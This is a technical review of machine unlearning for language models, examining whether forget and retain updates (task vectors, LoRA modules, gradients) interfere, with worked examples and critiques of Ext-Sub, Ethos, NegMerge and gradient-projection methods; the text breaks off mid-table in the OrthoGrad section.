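# Do forget and retain updates interfere in machine unlearning? The evidence from overlap measurements and orthogonality constraints

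## Background: forget updates, retain updates and what it means for them to interfere

Machine unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen part of its training data, while performing as before on everything else. Research on it began as a response to data protection rules such as the "right to be forgotten". Developers of large language models may also want to remove copyrighted text, private facts, toxic behaviour or hazardous knowledge. This is harder than deleting a record from a database, because a neural network does not store each document in a separate place. Training on one document changes a great many weights, and much of what the model can do depends on those same weights.

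Many unlearning methods compute two changes to the weights. A forget update lowers performance on the unwanted material, and a retain update preserves or restores performance elsewhere. If both updates act on the same parts of the network, each might partly cancel the other. Xinshuo Hu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such updates do share directions, and *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. Judging the claim and the test requires definitions, because "interfere" can mean at least three things.

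### The forget set, the retain set and the joint loss

The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set is the data on which the model should keep performing well; in the strict definition, it is all the rest of the training data. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the ideal as rerunning the original learning algorithm on the retain set alone. The resulting model was never trained on the forget set, so it is the reference point for approximate methods. But retraining a large language model is rarely practical, because it takes a great deal of computation and requires access to the entire training set (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*). Most work therefore tries to approximate retraining, starting from the existing model.

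In practice, the forget and retain sets fit the definition only loosely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two settings. In one, researchers fine-tune a model on a special dataset and then split that dataset in two. The TOFU benchmark does this with questions and answers about invented authors, some of whom the model should forget while retaining the others. In the other setting, the unwanted knowledge comes from pretraining, and researchers sample both sets from pretraining corpora or public text. The forget set need not come from the training data. Liu and colleagues mention that it could consist of harmful prompts with their responses, or synthetic text about a concept. The retain set in such cases is a small sample that stands in for everything the model should keep, so a method can maintain performance on the sample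 while damaging abilities it doesn't cover.

The usual training objective puts the two aims into one joint loss:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and α sets how much the retain term counts. Training adjusts θ to reduce the sum. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the common choices for each term. Gradient ascent sets L_forget to the negative of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, so lowering L_forget makes the forget text less likely. This negated loss has no lower bound, so other methods use a bounded loss or train the model towards a refusal such as "I don't know". The retain term is either the ordinary prediction loss or the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

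### Task vectors and LoRA modules

A developer can compute the two updates separately and combine them by arithmetic instead of training on both terms at once. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) describe the basic method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tune a pretrained model on a task, then subtract the old weights from the new ones to get a task vector. Adding this vector to the pretrained model, scaled by a chosen number, makes the model better at the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse. To reduce toxic output, a developer would fine-tune the model on toxic text, which makes it more toxic, and then subtract the task vector from the original model.

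A full task vector is as large as the model itself. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, produces a much smaller update. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update. For an input x, the layer now computes

h = W₀x + BAx

The matrix A has r rows, where r is a small number called the rank. Multiplying A by x gives r numbers, each measuring how far the input points along one row of A. The matrix B has r columns and turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. So the module responds to at most r input directions and writes to at most r output directions. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a module of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. At the start of training, A is random and B is zero, so the module changes nothing.

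A forget module is a LoRA module trained on the forget set, which the developer then subtracts. A retain module is one trained on the retain set, which the developer adds. (Some papers call a module trained on unwanted behaviour an anti-expert and one trained on good data an expert.) Writing F for the product BA of the forget module and R for that of the retain module, the combined layer is

W = W₀ − μF + λR

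with weights μ and λ that control how strongly each module acts. The order of training can differ. A developer may train both modules on the original model, or may subtract F first and then train R on the already altered model, as Xie and colleagues do. In the second case the retain module learns from a model that has already lost something, and part of what it learns may be a repair of that loss.

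The arithmetic has a trap, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, spell out. Reversing the sign of both B and A leaves their product unchanged, so to negate a module one must flip only one of them. Addition needs care too. Zhang and colleagues add the two A matrices together and the two B matrices together, and only then multiply:

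(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms combine the input side of one module with the output side of the other. They do not appear in the formula for W above, which adds the finished products. "Adding modules" may therefore produce different models from the same parts in different papers.

We can show how a retain module can cancel a forget module with a layer that has two inputs and two outputs. Let W₀ double each input. The unwanted behaviour is the response of the first output to the first input, which starts at 2. The forget module has column B = (1, 0) and row A = (1, 0), so F has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The developer subtracts F at full weight and then adds one of two retain modules at weight 0.5. The separate module has B = (0, 1) and A = (0, 1), and the overlapping module has B = (1, 1) and A = (1, 0).

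| Layer | First row | Second row | Unwanted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original W₀ | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| After subtracting F | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| Then adding the separate module | 1, 0 | 0, 2.5 | 1 |
| Then adding the overlapping module | 1.5, 0 | 0.5, 2 | 1.5 |

The separate module leaves the forgetting intact. The overlapping module brings back half of what the subtraction removed.

### Measuring shared directions

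Cosine similarity is the standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for orthogonal vectors, which are at right angles. A matrix can be treated as a vector by writing its entries in one long row. In the example, F has a cosine of 0 with the separate module and 0.71 with the overlapping one. Because the developer subtracts F and adds R, the two operations partly cancel when the cosine is positive and reinforce each other when it is negative.

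A single cosine can hide much of how two updates relate when each has several directions, so researchers also compare subspaces, the sets of all directions that can be built from a few basic ones. They apply a singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a list of paired input and output directions, ranked by strength. They then take the k strongest directions of each update and compute an overlap score. Hu and colleagues take the cosine between every direction of the first update and every direction of the second, square these cosines, sum them and divide by k, or by the smaller k if the two sets differ in size. The score is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are orthogonal. For the overlapping module it is 0.5 on the output side and 1 on the input side, so it matters which side a paper reports.

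Xie and colleagues use a variant in which they take the square root of the sum before dividing by k. They give its range as 0 to 1, but two identical subspaces score only 1/√k, or about 0.35 for k = 8. Neither version measures signs or strengths. A high score is therefore compatible with either cancellation or reinforcement, and the score stays the same if the developer doubles a module's weight, even though the model's behaviour may change a lot.

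Low overlap scores need as much care as high ones, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. If we pick two random unit vectors in d dimensions and choose the axes so that the first vector lies along one of them, the cosine between the vectors is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of its d coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, and it averages zero because positive and negative values are equally likely. In two dimensions, the typical size is 0.71. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific large dimensions* (Luisto, 2025) lists a width of 4,096 for the LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters, which gives a typical size of about 0.016.

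A report of "near zero" overlap means little without the chance level, which depends on what is being compared. For two random sets of k = 8 directions in d = 4,096 dimensions, the overlap score of Hu and colleagues is about k/d, or 0.002, and the variant of Xie and colleagues is about 1/√d, or 0.016. For two random 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the typical cosine is about 0.00024. A cosine of 0.01 is therefore unremarkable between two directions in the layer's output, but about forty times the chance level between two full updates.

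Even the random baseline may be too high or too low for trained modules. Zhang and colleagues deliberately start the modules they combine from the same random A. Two such modules share their input directions before training, so some overlap in those directions would reflect the starting point. A more informative control would compare the forget module with one trained the same way on unrelated data.

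### Three meanings of interference

One meaning of interference is that the forget and retain updates share directions in the weights. One can check this geometrically by comparing the two finished updates, without running the model, but the comparison ignores the model's inputs. A module changes nothing for an input that is orthogonal to every row of its A matrix, so two updates may overlap in directions that real text seldom uses.

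A second question concerns gradients on the actual data. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, start from the fact that, for a small step Δθ, the change in the retain loss is approximately the inner product of the retain gradient with that step. If the step follows the forget gradient downhill with step size η, then

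change in L_retain ≈ −η ⟨g_retain, g_forget⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, the same sum of products as in the cosine. When the inner product is negative, the step that improves forgetting makes the retain loss worse. This is gradient conflict. With g_forget = (1, 0), g_retain = (−0.5, 1) and η = 0.1, the retain loss rises by about 0.05. The harmful sign is the reverse of the one for modules, because the forget gradient here already belongs to a loss that training lowers, whereas the developer subtracts a forget module afterwards. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradient weight by weight, and Zhou and colleagues build that rescaling into their inner product.

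A gradient is computed at one training step on one batch of data, while a finished module is the sum of many steps, which LoRA confines to a few directions. Forget and retain gradients can therefore conflict during training even if the finished modules are orthogonal, and gradients that conflict at one step may agree at the next.

The third question is about behaviour: does adding the retain module bring back what the forget module took away? To put a number on it, choose a forget score, such as accuracy on questions about the forgotten topic, where a higher score means that the model has forgotten less. Measure it on the original model, after the subtraction, and again after adding the retain module. Then

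undoing share = (score after adding − score after subtraction) / (original score − score after subtraction)

If accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and then climbs to 0.30, the undoing share is 0.10/0.40, or 25%. A share of 0 means all of the forgetting remains, and a share of 1 means none does. The share is negative if the retain module lowers accuracy further. It is unstable when the subtraction barely lowered accuracy, because the denominator is then close to zero. The share also does not show why accuracy recovered. A heavy subtraction can damage a model so badly that it fails at everything. A retain module that repairs general fluency will then raise accuracy on the forgotten task too, whether or not the two modules share any directions.

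In the two-by-two layer, a retain update can undo part of a forget update's effect on behaviour even when the two updates are orthogonal. A third retain module, with B = (0, 1) and A = (1, 0), responds to the same input as the forget module but writes to the other output, so its cosine with F is exactly 0. If the next layer adds the two outputs together, their sum for the input (1, 0) is 2 in the original model and 1 after the subtraction. Adding the third module at weight 0.5 raises the sum to 1.5, so the undoing share is 50%.

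### Soft penalties and hard projections

Researchers have two main tools to keep two updates from overlapping. One is an orthogonality penalty, an extra term in the training loss that grows with the overlap between the module in training and an earlier one. The penalty is a soft constraint because training minimizes it together with the prediction loss, so some overlap will remain wherever removing it would reduce accuracy too much. How much remains depends on the weight of the penalty, so an experiment that uses one should also report the resulting overlap.

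A projection is a hard constraint. One collects the protected directions as the columns of a matrix U, chosen to be orthogonal and of length 1, and removes from an update Δ everything that lies along them:

Δ′ = Δ − UUᵀΔ

The remaining component is orthogonal to every protected direction, up to rounding error. Zhou and colleagues project the forget gradient this way, taking the protected directions from retain gradients, so to first order the forget step leaves the retain loss unchanged. This guarantee covers only small steps and the protected directions, which they estimate from a small batch of retain data. A larger step can still change the retain loss through the curvature of the loss.

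A projection's effect depends on which directions it protects. In the two-by-two layer, suppose we protect the forget module's output direction, (1, 0), and project the overlapping retain module away from it. This deletes the retain module's first row and leaves exactly the third module. When the next layer adds the two outputs, the original overlapping module undoes all of the forgetting. The projected version still undoes half, even though it is orthogonal to F.

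## 2022 to 2024: subtracting modules, and the claim that they share directions

### Forgetting by subtraction

In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on GPT-2 Large. Fine-tuning the model on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 out of 1 raised the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model brought the share down to 0.8%. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles to check that the model could still handle ordinary text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

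The rise in perplexity is small partly because they tried subtraction weights from 0 to 1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. The result is the amount of toxicity they could remove within that limit. Other methods did worse. Gradient ascent on the toxic comments eliminated toxic output but pushed perplexity above ten billion, which means the model could no longer predict language. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxic output to 1.8% at a perplexity of 17.2. Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the task vector changed neither toxic output nor perplexity.

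They ran the same test on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They chose eight tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs or car models, and subtracted the vector for each task in turn. As a control, they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, and accepted only weights that preserved at least 95% of the original accuracy. In the largest model, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector with the same length in every layer left average target accuracy at 60.9%, with ImageNet also at 72.9%, so the forgetting came mostly from the task vector's direction, not its size.

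Ilharco and colleagues also computed cosines between the CLIP task vectors and found the vectors "typically close to orthogonal". The cosines were highest between tasks that need the same skill, such as reading digits or classifying satellite images. The researchers speculated that near-orthogonality is why developers can add several vectors with little interference.

That finding is weak evidence about forget and retain updates. The comparison was meant to explain addition, and each vector in it came from a different image task. No pair consisted of an update on a forget set and an update on the matching retain set. A cosine that looks like zero on a chart can also be well above chance. Two random vectors with 100 million entries have a typical cosine of 0.0001, so a cosine of 0.02 is 200 times the chance level.

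In their experiments, subtraction worked worst for cars and for outdoor and indoor scenes, whose images resemble many in ImageNet. Scene accuracy in the largest model fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. To test whether this resemblance limited forgetting, they removed all wheeled vehicles from the control for cars, and all structures and geological formations from the control for scenes. If it did, removing these classes should have allowed a heavier subtraction and more forgetting. Car accuracy after subtraction stayed at 32.0%, and scene accuracy dropped from 50.8% to 48.1%, so the resemblance explained little of the difficulty.

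The gain in accuracy during fine-tuning was a better predictor. The more accuracy rose, the more it fell after subtraction. A model that already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly has little left to learn, so its task vector gives no clear direction to reverse. *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024) describes this problem for text that a model has already memorized, and proposes weakening the memorization with a few epochs of gradient ascent before computing a task vector and subtracting it.

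### Subtraction with LoRA modules

Zhang and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment in 2023 with LoRA modules. Subtracting a toxic module cut GPT-2 Large's toxic output from 5.8% to 0.1%, and perplexity rose from 16.44 to 16.67. When they instead fine-tuned all the weights and subtracted the resulting change, toxic output fell only to 2.0%, with a perplexity of 16.94. They suggested that LoRA did better because it changes far fewer parameters and so disturbs fewer unrelated abilities, but did not test this explanation.

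They then turned to Alpaca-LoRA, a version of the language model LLaMA that follows instructions. Here the useful behaviour itself comes from a LoRA module, which we can call θ₁. Zhang and colleagues continued training θ₁ on toxic instruction data to obtain θ_toxic, and subtracted only the difference between the two:

θ_new = θ₁ − λ(θ_toxic − θ₁) = (1 + λ)θ₁ − λθ_toxic

The weights 1 + λ and −λ sum to 1, so anything identical in both modules keeps its original strength. With λ = 0.4, the number of toxic answers to 100 toxic instructions fell from 20 to 6. On 100 ordinary instructions, the model gave no toxic answers before or after the subtraction, and its helpfulness rating from GPT-4 fell from 7.87 to 7.63.

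### The claim that expert and anti-expert share a general ability

Xinshuo Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* that subtracting a whole module removes too much. They reasoned that a module trained to produce convincing lies (the "anti-expert") and one trained on good answers (the "expert") must both support grammatical, coherent writing. If both store this ability in a common direction, subtracting the anti-expert from the expert also removes some of what makes the expert useful. (This is a different group from the Hu and colleagues who introduced LoRA.)

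To test the idea, they trained rank-16 modules on LLaMA-7B. They made two experts from the instruction datasets Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. For the matching anti-experts, they kept the instructions and asked ChatGPT to write new responses with slightly changed facts, so that the answers seemed correct but were wrong. They made another anti-expert from the toxic instruction data of Zhang and colleagues.

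Their method, Extraction-before-Subtraction (Ext-Sub), requires no further training. It works on the product BA of each module, one row at a time. A row determines how one output of the layer depends on the layer's inputs. Let v⁺ be a row of the expert and v⁻ the same row of the anti-expert. Hu and colleagues assume that a row's direction represents a capability and its length represents the strength of that capability. They then proceed in four steps.

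1. Scale both rows to length 1 and add them. The sum, g = v⁺/|v⁺| + v⁻/|v⁻|, points halfway between the two rows, and they take it as the direction of the general capability.
2. Project v⁻ onto g. The result, general = ((v⁻·g)/(g·g)) g, is the part of the anti-expert that they want to spare.
3. Subtract this part from v⁻. What remains, Ext(v⁻) = v⁻ − general, is the "deficiency", meaning the untruthfulness or toxicity.
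4. Subtract only the deficiency from the expert: v′ = v⁺ − λ Ext(v⁻).

Stacking the new rows gives the new module, which the paper compares with plain subtraction, v⁺ − λv⁻. The table gives the results for the Alpaca-GPT4 expert, all in percent. The truthfulness columns use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. ChatGPT judged whether the free-form answers were true.

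| Module | Correct option ranked first | Free answers judged true | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 33.3 | 31.3 | 12.5 |
| Anti-expert | 25.8 | 8.1 | 49.0 |
| Plain subtraction, best weight | 33.5 | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 1.0 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 9.0 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 2.0 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 6.0 |

Ext-Sub did better than plain subtraction, though by modest margins. The toxicity test has 200 instructions, so the difference between 10.0% and 9.0% is two responses. With the WizardLM expert, Ext-Sub at λ = 1.0 ranked the correct option first on 32.7% of questions, against 32.4% for plain subtraction, and it did not improve the share of answers judged true. On a benchmark of errors in summaries, however, plain subtraction did slightly better with both experts.

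The case for Ext-Sub rests more on results at higher weights. Plain subtraction improved truthfulness most at a weight of only 0.2. Above 0.6, the model's language broke down and it began to repeat itself. One test question asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life. The expert wrongly chose the tortoise. After plain subtraction at weight 0.6, the model still chose the tortoise, then looped through sentences about moving slowly and steadily. At weight 1.0, it produced a string of one-line remarks about the two animals, separated by the markers that divide speakers in the training data. With Ext-Sub at λ = 1.0, it answered fluently that a hare is generally faster.

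At its best weight, however, plain subtraction did no visible damage on three further benchmarks of factual knowledge, school mathematics and reasoning. The average score was 25.1 for the Alpaca-GPT4 expert, 25.2 after plain subtraction at weight 0.2 and 24.6 after Ext-Sub at λ = 1.0. The anti-expert itself scored 23.6, which fits the idea that it retained most general abilities. But LLaMA-7B has much of that ability without either module, so similar scores do not show that the two modules hold the same thing. Hu and colleagues infer that the modules share a direction from the fact that Ext-Sub works, and report no cosine or overlap score between expert and anti-expert in the paper or its appendix.

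### Why the success of Ext-Sub cannot show a shared direction

A short calculation, which does not appear in the paper, undercuts that inference. Write u⁺ and u⁻ for the two rows scaled to length 1, and c for the cosine between them. Then g = u⁺ + u⁻, so g·g = 2 + 2c and v⁻·g = |v⁻|(1 + c). Putting these into the projection gives

general = (|v⁻|(1 + c) / (2 + 2c)) g = (|v⁻|/2)(u⁺ + u⁻)

The cosine cancels out. Whatever the angle between the rows, the "general" part is half of v⁻ plus an equally long piece of the expert's own direction. (The one exception is a pair of exactly opposite rows, for which g is zero and the projection is undefined.) Subtracting this part from v⁻ and the remainder from v⁺ gives

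v′ = (1 + λ|v⁻| / (2|v⁺|)) v⁺ − (λ/2) v⁻

So Ext-Sub is plain subtraction at half the weight, applied to a scaled-up expert. It never checks whether the modules have anything in common.

For example, the expert row v⁺ = (4, 0) and the anti-expert row v⁻ = (0, 2) are orthogonal. Scaled to unit length, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which sum to g = (1, 1). Projecting v⁻ onto g gives a "general capability" of (1, 1), although the rows share no direction. This projection has a length of 1.41, or 71% of the length of v⁻. The deficiency is (0, 2) − (1, 1) = (−1, 1), and subtracting it from the expert at λ = 1 gives (5, −1). The table compares this case with v⁻ = (1.2, 1.6), which has the same length but a cosine of 0.6 with v⁺.

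| Operation | Orthogonal rows | Overlapping rows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction, weight 1 | (4, −2) | (2.8, −1.6) |
| Plain subtraction, weight 0.5 | (4, −1) | (3.4, −0.8) |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 1 | (5, −1) | (4.4, −0.8) |

In both columns Ext-Sub equals plain subtraction at weight 0.5 with an extra (1, 0) along the expert.

Hu and colleagues also mention, without explaining it, that Ext-Sub removed slightly less toxicity than plain subtraction at the same λ. This is unsurprising if Ext-Sub subtracts half as much of the anti-expert, as the formula implies. The formula also changes how we should read their comparison, because the best plain subtraction for truthfulness removed 20% of the anti-expert, whereas Ext-Sub at λ = 2.0 removed all of it, including any general ability it contained. The model stayed fluent because Ext-Sub also lengthened each expert row by the full length of the matching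 anti-expert row.

There are at least two reasons why a longer expert row could help. Suppose first that Hu and colleagues are right and both rows contain a shared part s, so that v⁺ = s + e and v⁻ = s + d. Plain subtraction leaves (1 − λ)s, which shrinks to nothing at weight 1. If the two rows have equal length, Ext-Sub gives

v′ = s + (1 + λ/2)e − (λ/2)d

and the shared part survives at full strength. But suppose instead that s is zero. Ext-Sub still adds only half as much of −d as plain subtraction does, and it strengthens e, so the disturbance is smaller relative to the expert. Either account predicts less degeneration at a given λ. The broken output at weight 1.0 does suggest that the model had lost the question-and-answer format, which both modules would have learned from the same instructions. That makes some sharing plausible, but nobody measured it.

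When the rows have equal length, the weights on expert and anti-expert sum to 1, as in the formula Zhang and colleagues used for Alpaca-LoRA, and Ext-Sub at λ is the same combination as theirs at λ/2. In practice the results would differ, because Zhang and colleagues trained their toxic module from the expert and combined the A and B matrices separately. Hu and colleagues attribute plain subtraction, v⁺ − λv⁻, to Zhang and colleagues and use it as their baseline. They did not test the version with weights summing to 1, which already preserves anything the two modules share.

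Some simple controls would have separated the explanations. One is to measure the cosine between matching rows. Another is to run plain subtraction at λ/2, with and without the scaled-up expert. A third is to remove only the component of v⁻ along v⁺ before subtracting, so that the vector subtracted is v⁻ − (v⁻·u⁺)u⁺. If the rows are orthogonal, this is the same as plain subtraction, so it could do better only if the modules overlapped.

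The formula also shows that a developer can store the new module exactly as an ordinary LoRA module, although Hu and colleagues warn that their operation may produce a high-rank matrix that would take more disk space than one. The new module is the expert with rescaled rows minus a multiple of the anti-expert. Rescaling rows does not raise the rank, so two modules of rank 16 give a result of rank 32 at most.

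### Ethos: sorting an update by the size of its components

In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) cite Hu and colleagues for the same claim, that task vectors mix unwanted knowledge with general knowledge. They separate the two by how much training changes the model along each direction. They reason that a pretrained model already has plenty of general knowledge, so further training changes it little along general directions. Large changes should therefore reflect new knowledge, such as toxicity.

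In the notation used so far, they train a retain module R on harmless data and a forget module F on unwanted data, both starting from the original weights W₀. They then apply a singular value decomposition to the matrix with the retain module added:

W₀ + R = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are input directions and the columns of U are output directions. The method then expresses the forget module F in these directions as UᵀFV, where each entry measures how strongly F connects one input direction to one output direction. It sets to zero every entry smaller than 3% of the largest and converts the result back into a filtered module F̃. The final weights are W₀ + R − μF̃.

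The main experiment used OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The forget data were toxic online comments, and the retain data were non-toxic ones. The subtraction weight μ was 0.6 throughout.

| Weights | Toxicity score | Toxic responses | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₀ | 0.222 | 15.5% | 12.52 |
| W₀ − μF | 0.037 | 1.0% | 16.65 |
| W₀ + R − μF | 0.020 | 1.0% | 12.68 |
| W₀ + R − μF̃ (Ethos) | 0.014 | 0.0% | 12.59 |
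| W₀ − μF̃ | 0.045 | 1.5% | 16.60 |

Ethos has the lowest toxicity, and its perplexity is close to the original model's. But nearly all of its improvement over plain subtraction comes from the retain module. Adding that module without the filter lowers perplexity by 3.97 points, and adding the filter lowers it by another 0.09. Used alone, the filter lowers perplexity by 0.05 and leaves slightly more toxicity than plain subtraction. Gao and colleagues conclude that the filter needs the retain module to align the two sets of directions. The results are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the retain module itself produces most of the improvement.

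Further tests gave the filter little more support. Gao and colleagues also tried to make GPT-Neo 1.3B forget passages it had memorized, this time without a retain module. The original model completed 44.7% of the passages word for word. Plain subtraction reduced this to 3.8%, and subtraction with the filter to 4.4%. In GPT-2 models, Ethos reduced stereotypes about gender and religion with less damage than plain subtraction, but in the largest model it did worse on race.

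Their ablation also lets us compute the undoing share, the fraction of forgetting lost when the retain module R is added. For OPT-1.3B, the subtraction lowers the toxicity score from 0.222 to 0.037, and adding R lowers it further to 0.020. The undoing share is therefore −9%, meaning that R slightly strengthened the forgetting. The share is −42% for a model with 125 million parameters and +16% for one with 350 million, where adding R raises the score from 0.053 to 0.081. Each figure comes from a single training run and 200 generated texts, so the differences between models may be noise.

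These figures also come from a setting that favours the retain module, which was trained on non-toxic comments. Ilharco and colleagues had already found that such training lowers toxicity by itself, so a retain set of unrelated text would be a harder test. Still, the result shows that a retain module can repair a forget module's damage almost completely without restoring the unwanted behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' stereotype experiments, paired sentences differ in a few words, such as "women" and "men". They suggest that the forget module learns the common context as well as the stereotype, so subtracting all of it may make the model forget the whole sentence. They argue that the filter takes the context out of the forget module, so that the subtraction removes the stereotype but not the context.

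Separation becomes harder when the unwanted skill is part of a wanted one. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that finds a subspace of the weights for each of two related tasks, makes the target task's subspace orthogonal to the other, and then removes it. One pair was plain arithmetic and GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. The method lowered the GSM8K score while preserving arithmetic performance, but when arithmetic was the target, neither score fell. This is probably because word problems require arithmetic, so excluding everything GSM8K uses left nothing of arithmetic to remove. An older unlearning method, run for comparison, cut arithmetic accuracy from 99.1% to 6.3%, but it also cut GSM8K accuracy from 48.3% to 18.3%.

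### How much depends on the forget vector

Training on the same forget set with different settings produces different forget updates, although all of these experiments treat the update as fixed. Kim, Han and Choe (2024) found in *NegMerge* that accuracy on the forget and retain sets after subtraction could vary by up to 15 percentage points depending on the fine-tuning settings. To make use of this variation, they fine-tuned 30 CLIP models on each forget set and averaged the resulting task vectors, keeping only the entries that had the same sign in all 30 and setting the rest to zero.

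In the smallest CLIP model, subtracting this merged vector lowered average accuracy on the forgotten tasks to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector. ImageNet accuracy was about 60% in both cases. Kim and colleagues believe that weights with conflicting signs have more to do with the retain set. When they checked this by subtracting only those weights, accuracy at identifying car models fell from 59.6% to 40.2%. Subtracting only the consistent weights lowered it to 27.4%. The conflicting weights therefore contributed less to forgetting, but still contributed substantially. *Unmerge* (2026) still uses both negated task vectors and NegMerge as baselines.

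Changing the fine-tuning method made a much larger difference than merging. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) proposes fine-tuning a linearized model, which is a straight-line approximation of the network around its pretrained weights. With this approach, Kim and colleagues' best single vector lowered accuracy on the forgotten tasks to 8.9%, again with about 60% on ImageNet. The theory is that task arithmetic works when each task vector changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task, a property called "weight disentanglement". CLIP comes close to this for small changes to its weights, and linearization brings it closer, although linearized models are less accurate on individual tasks.

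Weight disentanglement depends on how task vectors affect a model's outputs, and two vectors can satisfy or violate it at various angles. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that if a model uses separate internal features for separate tasks, then under the linear approximation its task vectors are disentangled, and groups of columns in its weight matrices are orthogonal. This orthogonality is between columns of a single weight matrix, not between a forget update and a retain update.

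## 2025: conflict between forget and retain gradients, and methods that project it away

Subtracting a task vector or a LoRA module combines two finished updates. Training on the joint loss instead combines a forget gradient with a retain gradient at every step, so the two can interfere during training. Researchers in multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks at once, already dealt with this kind of interference by removing the part of one task's gradient that harms another task. *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning* (2024) applies this idea to unlearning by making the forget gradient orthogonal to the retain gradient. Four methods from 2025 build on this idea. OrthoGrad and Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU) project the forget gradient, UNO adds an orthogonality penalty, and Learning to Unlearn while Retaining (LUR) tries to make the two gradients agree.

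### Which sign counts as conflict

To first order, a small step Δθ changes the retain loss by ⟨r, Δθ⟩, where r is the gradient of the retain loss. Let a be the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set. Gradient ascent with step size η takes the step Δθ = ηa, so the retain loss changes by η⟨r, a⟩. A positive inner product therefore increases the retain loss. In that case, ordinary training on the forget set and on the retain set would change the weights in similar ways, so reversing training on the forget set also reverses part of the training on the retain set.

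Other researchers negate the forget loss and then descend. Their forget gradient is g = −a, so the step is the same, but now a negative inner product with r is harmful. The table shows both conventions for r = (1, 0), a = (0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1.

| Convention | Forget gradient | Cosine with r | Step | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent on the prediction loss | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.06, 0.08) | +0.06 |
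| Descent on the negated loss | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | (0.06, 0.08) | +0.06 |

The papers on OrthoGrad and UNO use the first convention, and those on LUR and GU use the second. "Aligned" gradients are therefore a problem in the first two papers and the goal in the LUR paper, although all of these methods are meant to prevent the same damage.

The same inner product also determines how much forgetting a retain step undoes. To first order, a step of −ηr changes the prediction loss on the forget set by −η⟨r, a⟩, or −0.06 in the example. This lowers the loss on the forget set by as much as the forget step raised it on the retain set.

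### OrthoGrad: protecting each retain example separately

*Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where a developer has only a small retain set, for instance because a company released a model without its training data. Ideally, the developer would change the weights while keeping the loss on every retain example constant. If the gradients of the N retain examples are linearly independent, the weight settings that keep these losses constant form a smooth surface with d − N dimensions, where d is the number of weights. The directions along this surface are the ones orthogonal to every retain example's gradient.

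Following the surface exactly would require the gradients of the whole retain set at every step. OrthoGrad approximates it with batches:

1. Compute the average forget gradient a on a batch of forget data.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each of the k examples in a retain batch.
3. Convert these gradients into k orthogonal directions of length 1, q₁ to q_k, that span the same subspace.
4. Remove the forget gradient's component along each direction: a⊥ = a − Σ ⟨a, qᵢ⟩ qᵢ.
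5. Take a step that ascends along a⊥ and descends along the average retain gradient, with a weight that balances the two.

The steps train a single LoRA module, which the developer merges into the model at the end, so there are no separate forget and retain modules to compare.

Averaging the retain gradients before projecting would offer less protection. For instance, two retain examples with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an average gradient of (1, 0). The forget gradient (0, 1) is orthogonal to this average, so projecting against the average leaves it unchanged. A step along the forget gradient then raises the loss on the first example and lowers it on the second by the same amount. Projecting against both retain gradients prevents this, but in two dimensions it also rules out any forget step.

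The researchers tested the method on Whisper-Tiny, a small speech recognition model, by making it forget one speaker. They measured the word error rate, the percentage of words the model gets wrong, which should be high for the forgotten speaker and low for everyone else. The table gives averages over five speakers.

| Method | Error on new recordings of the forgotten speaker | Error on the general test set |
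|---|---|---|
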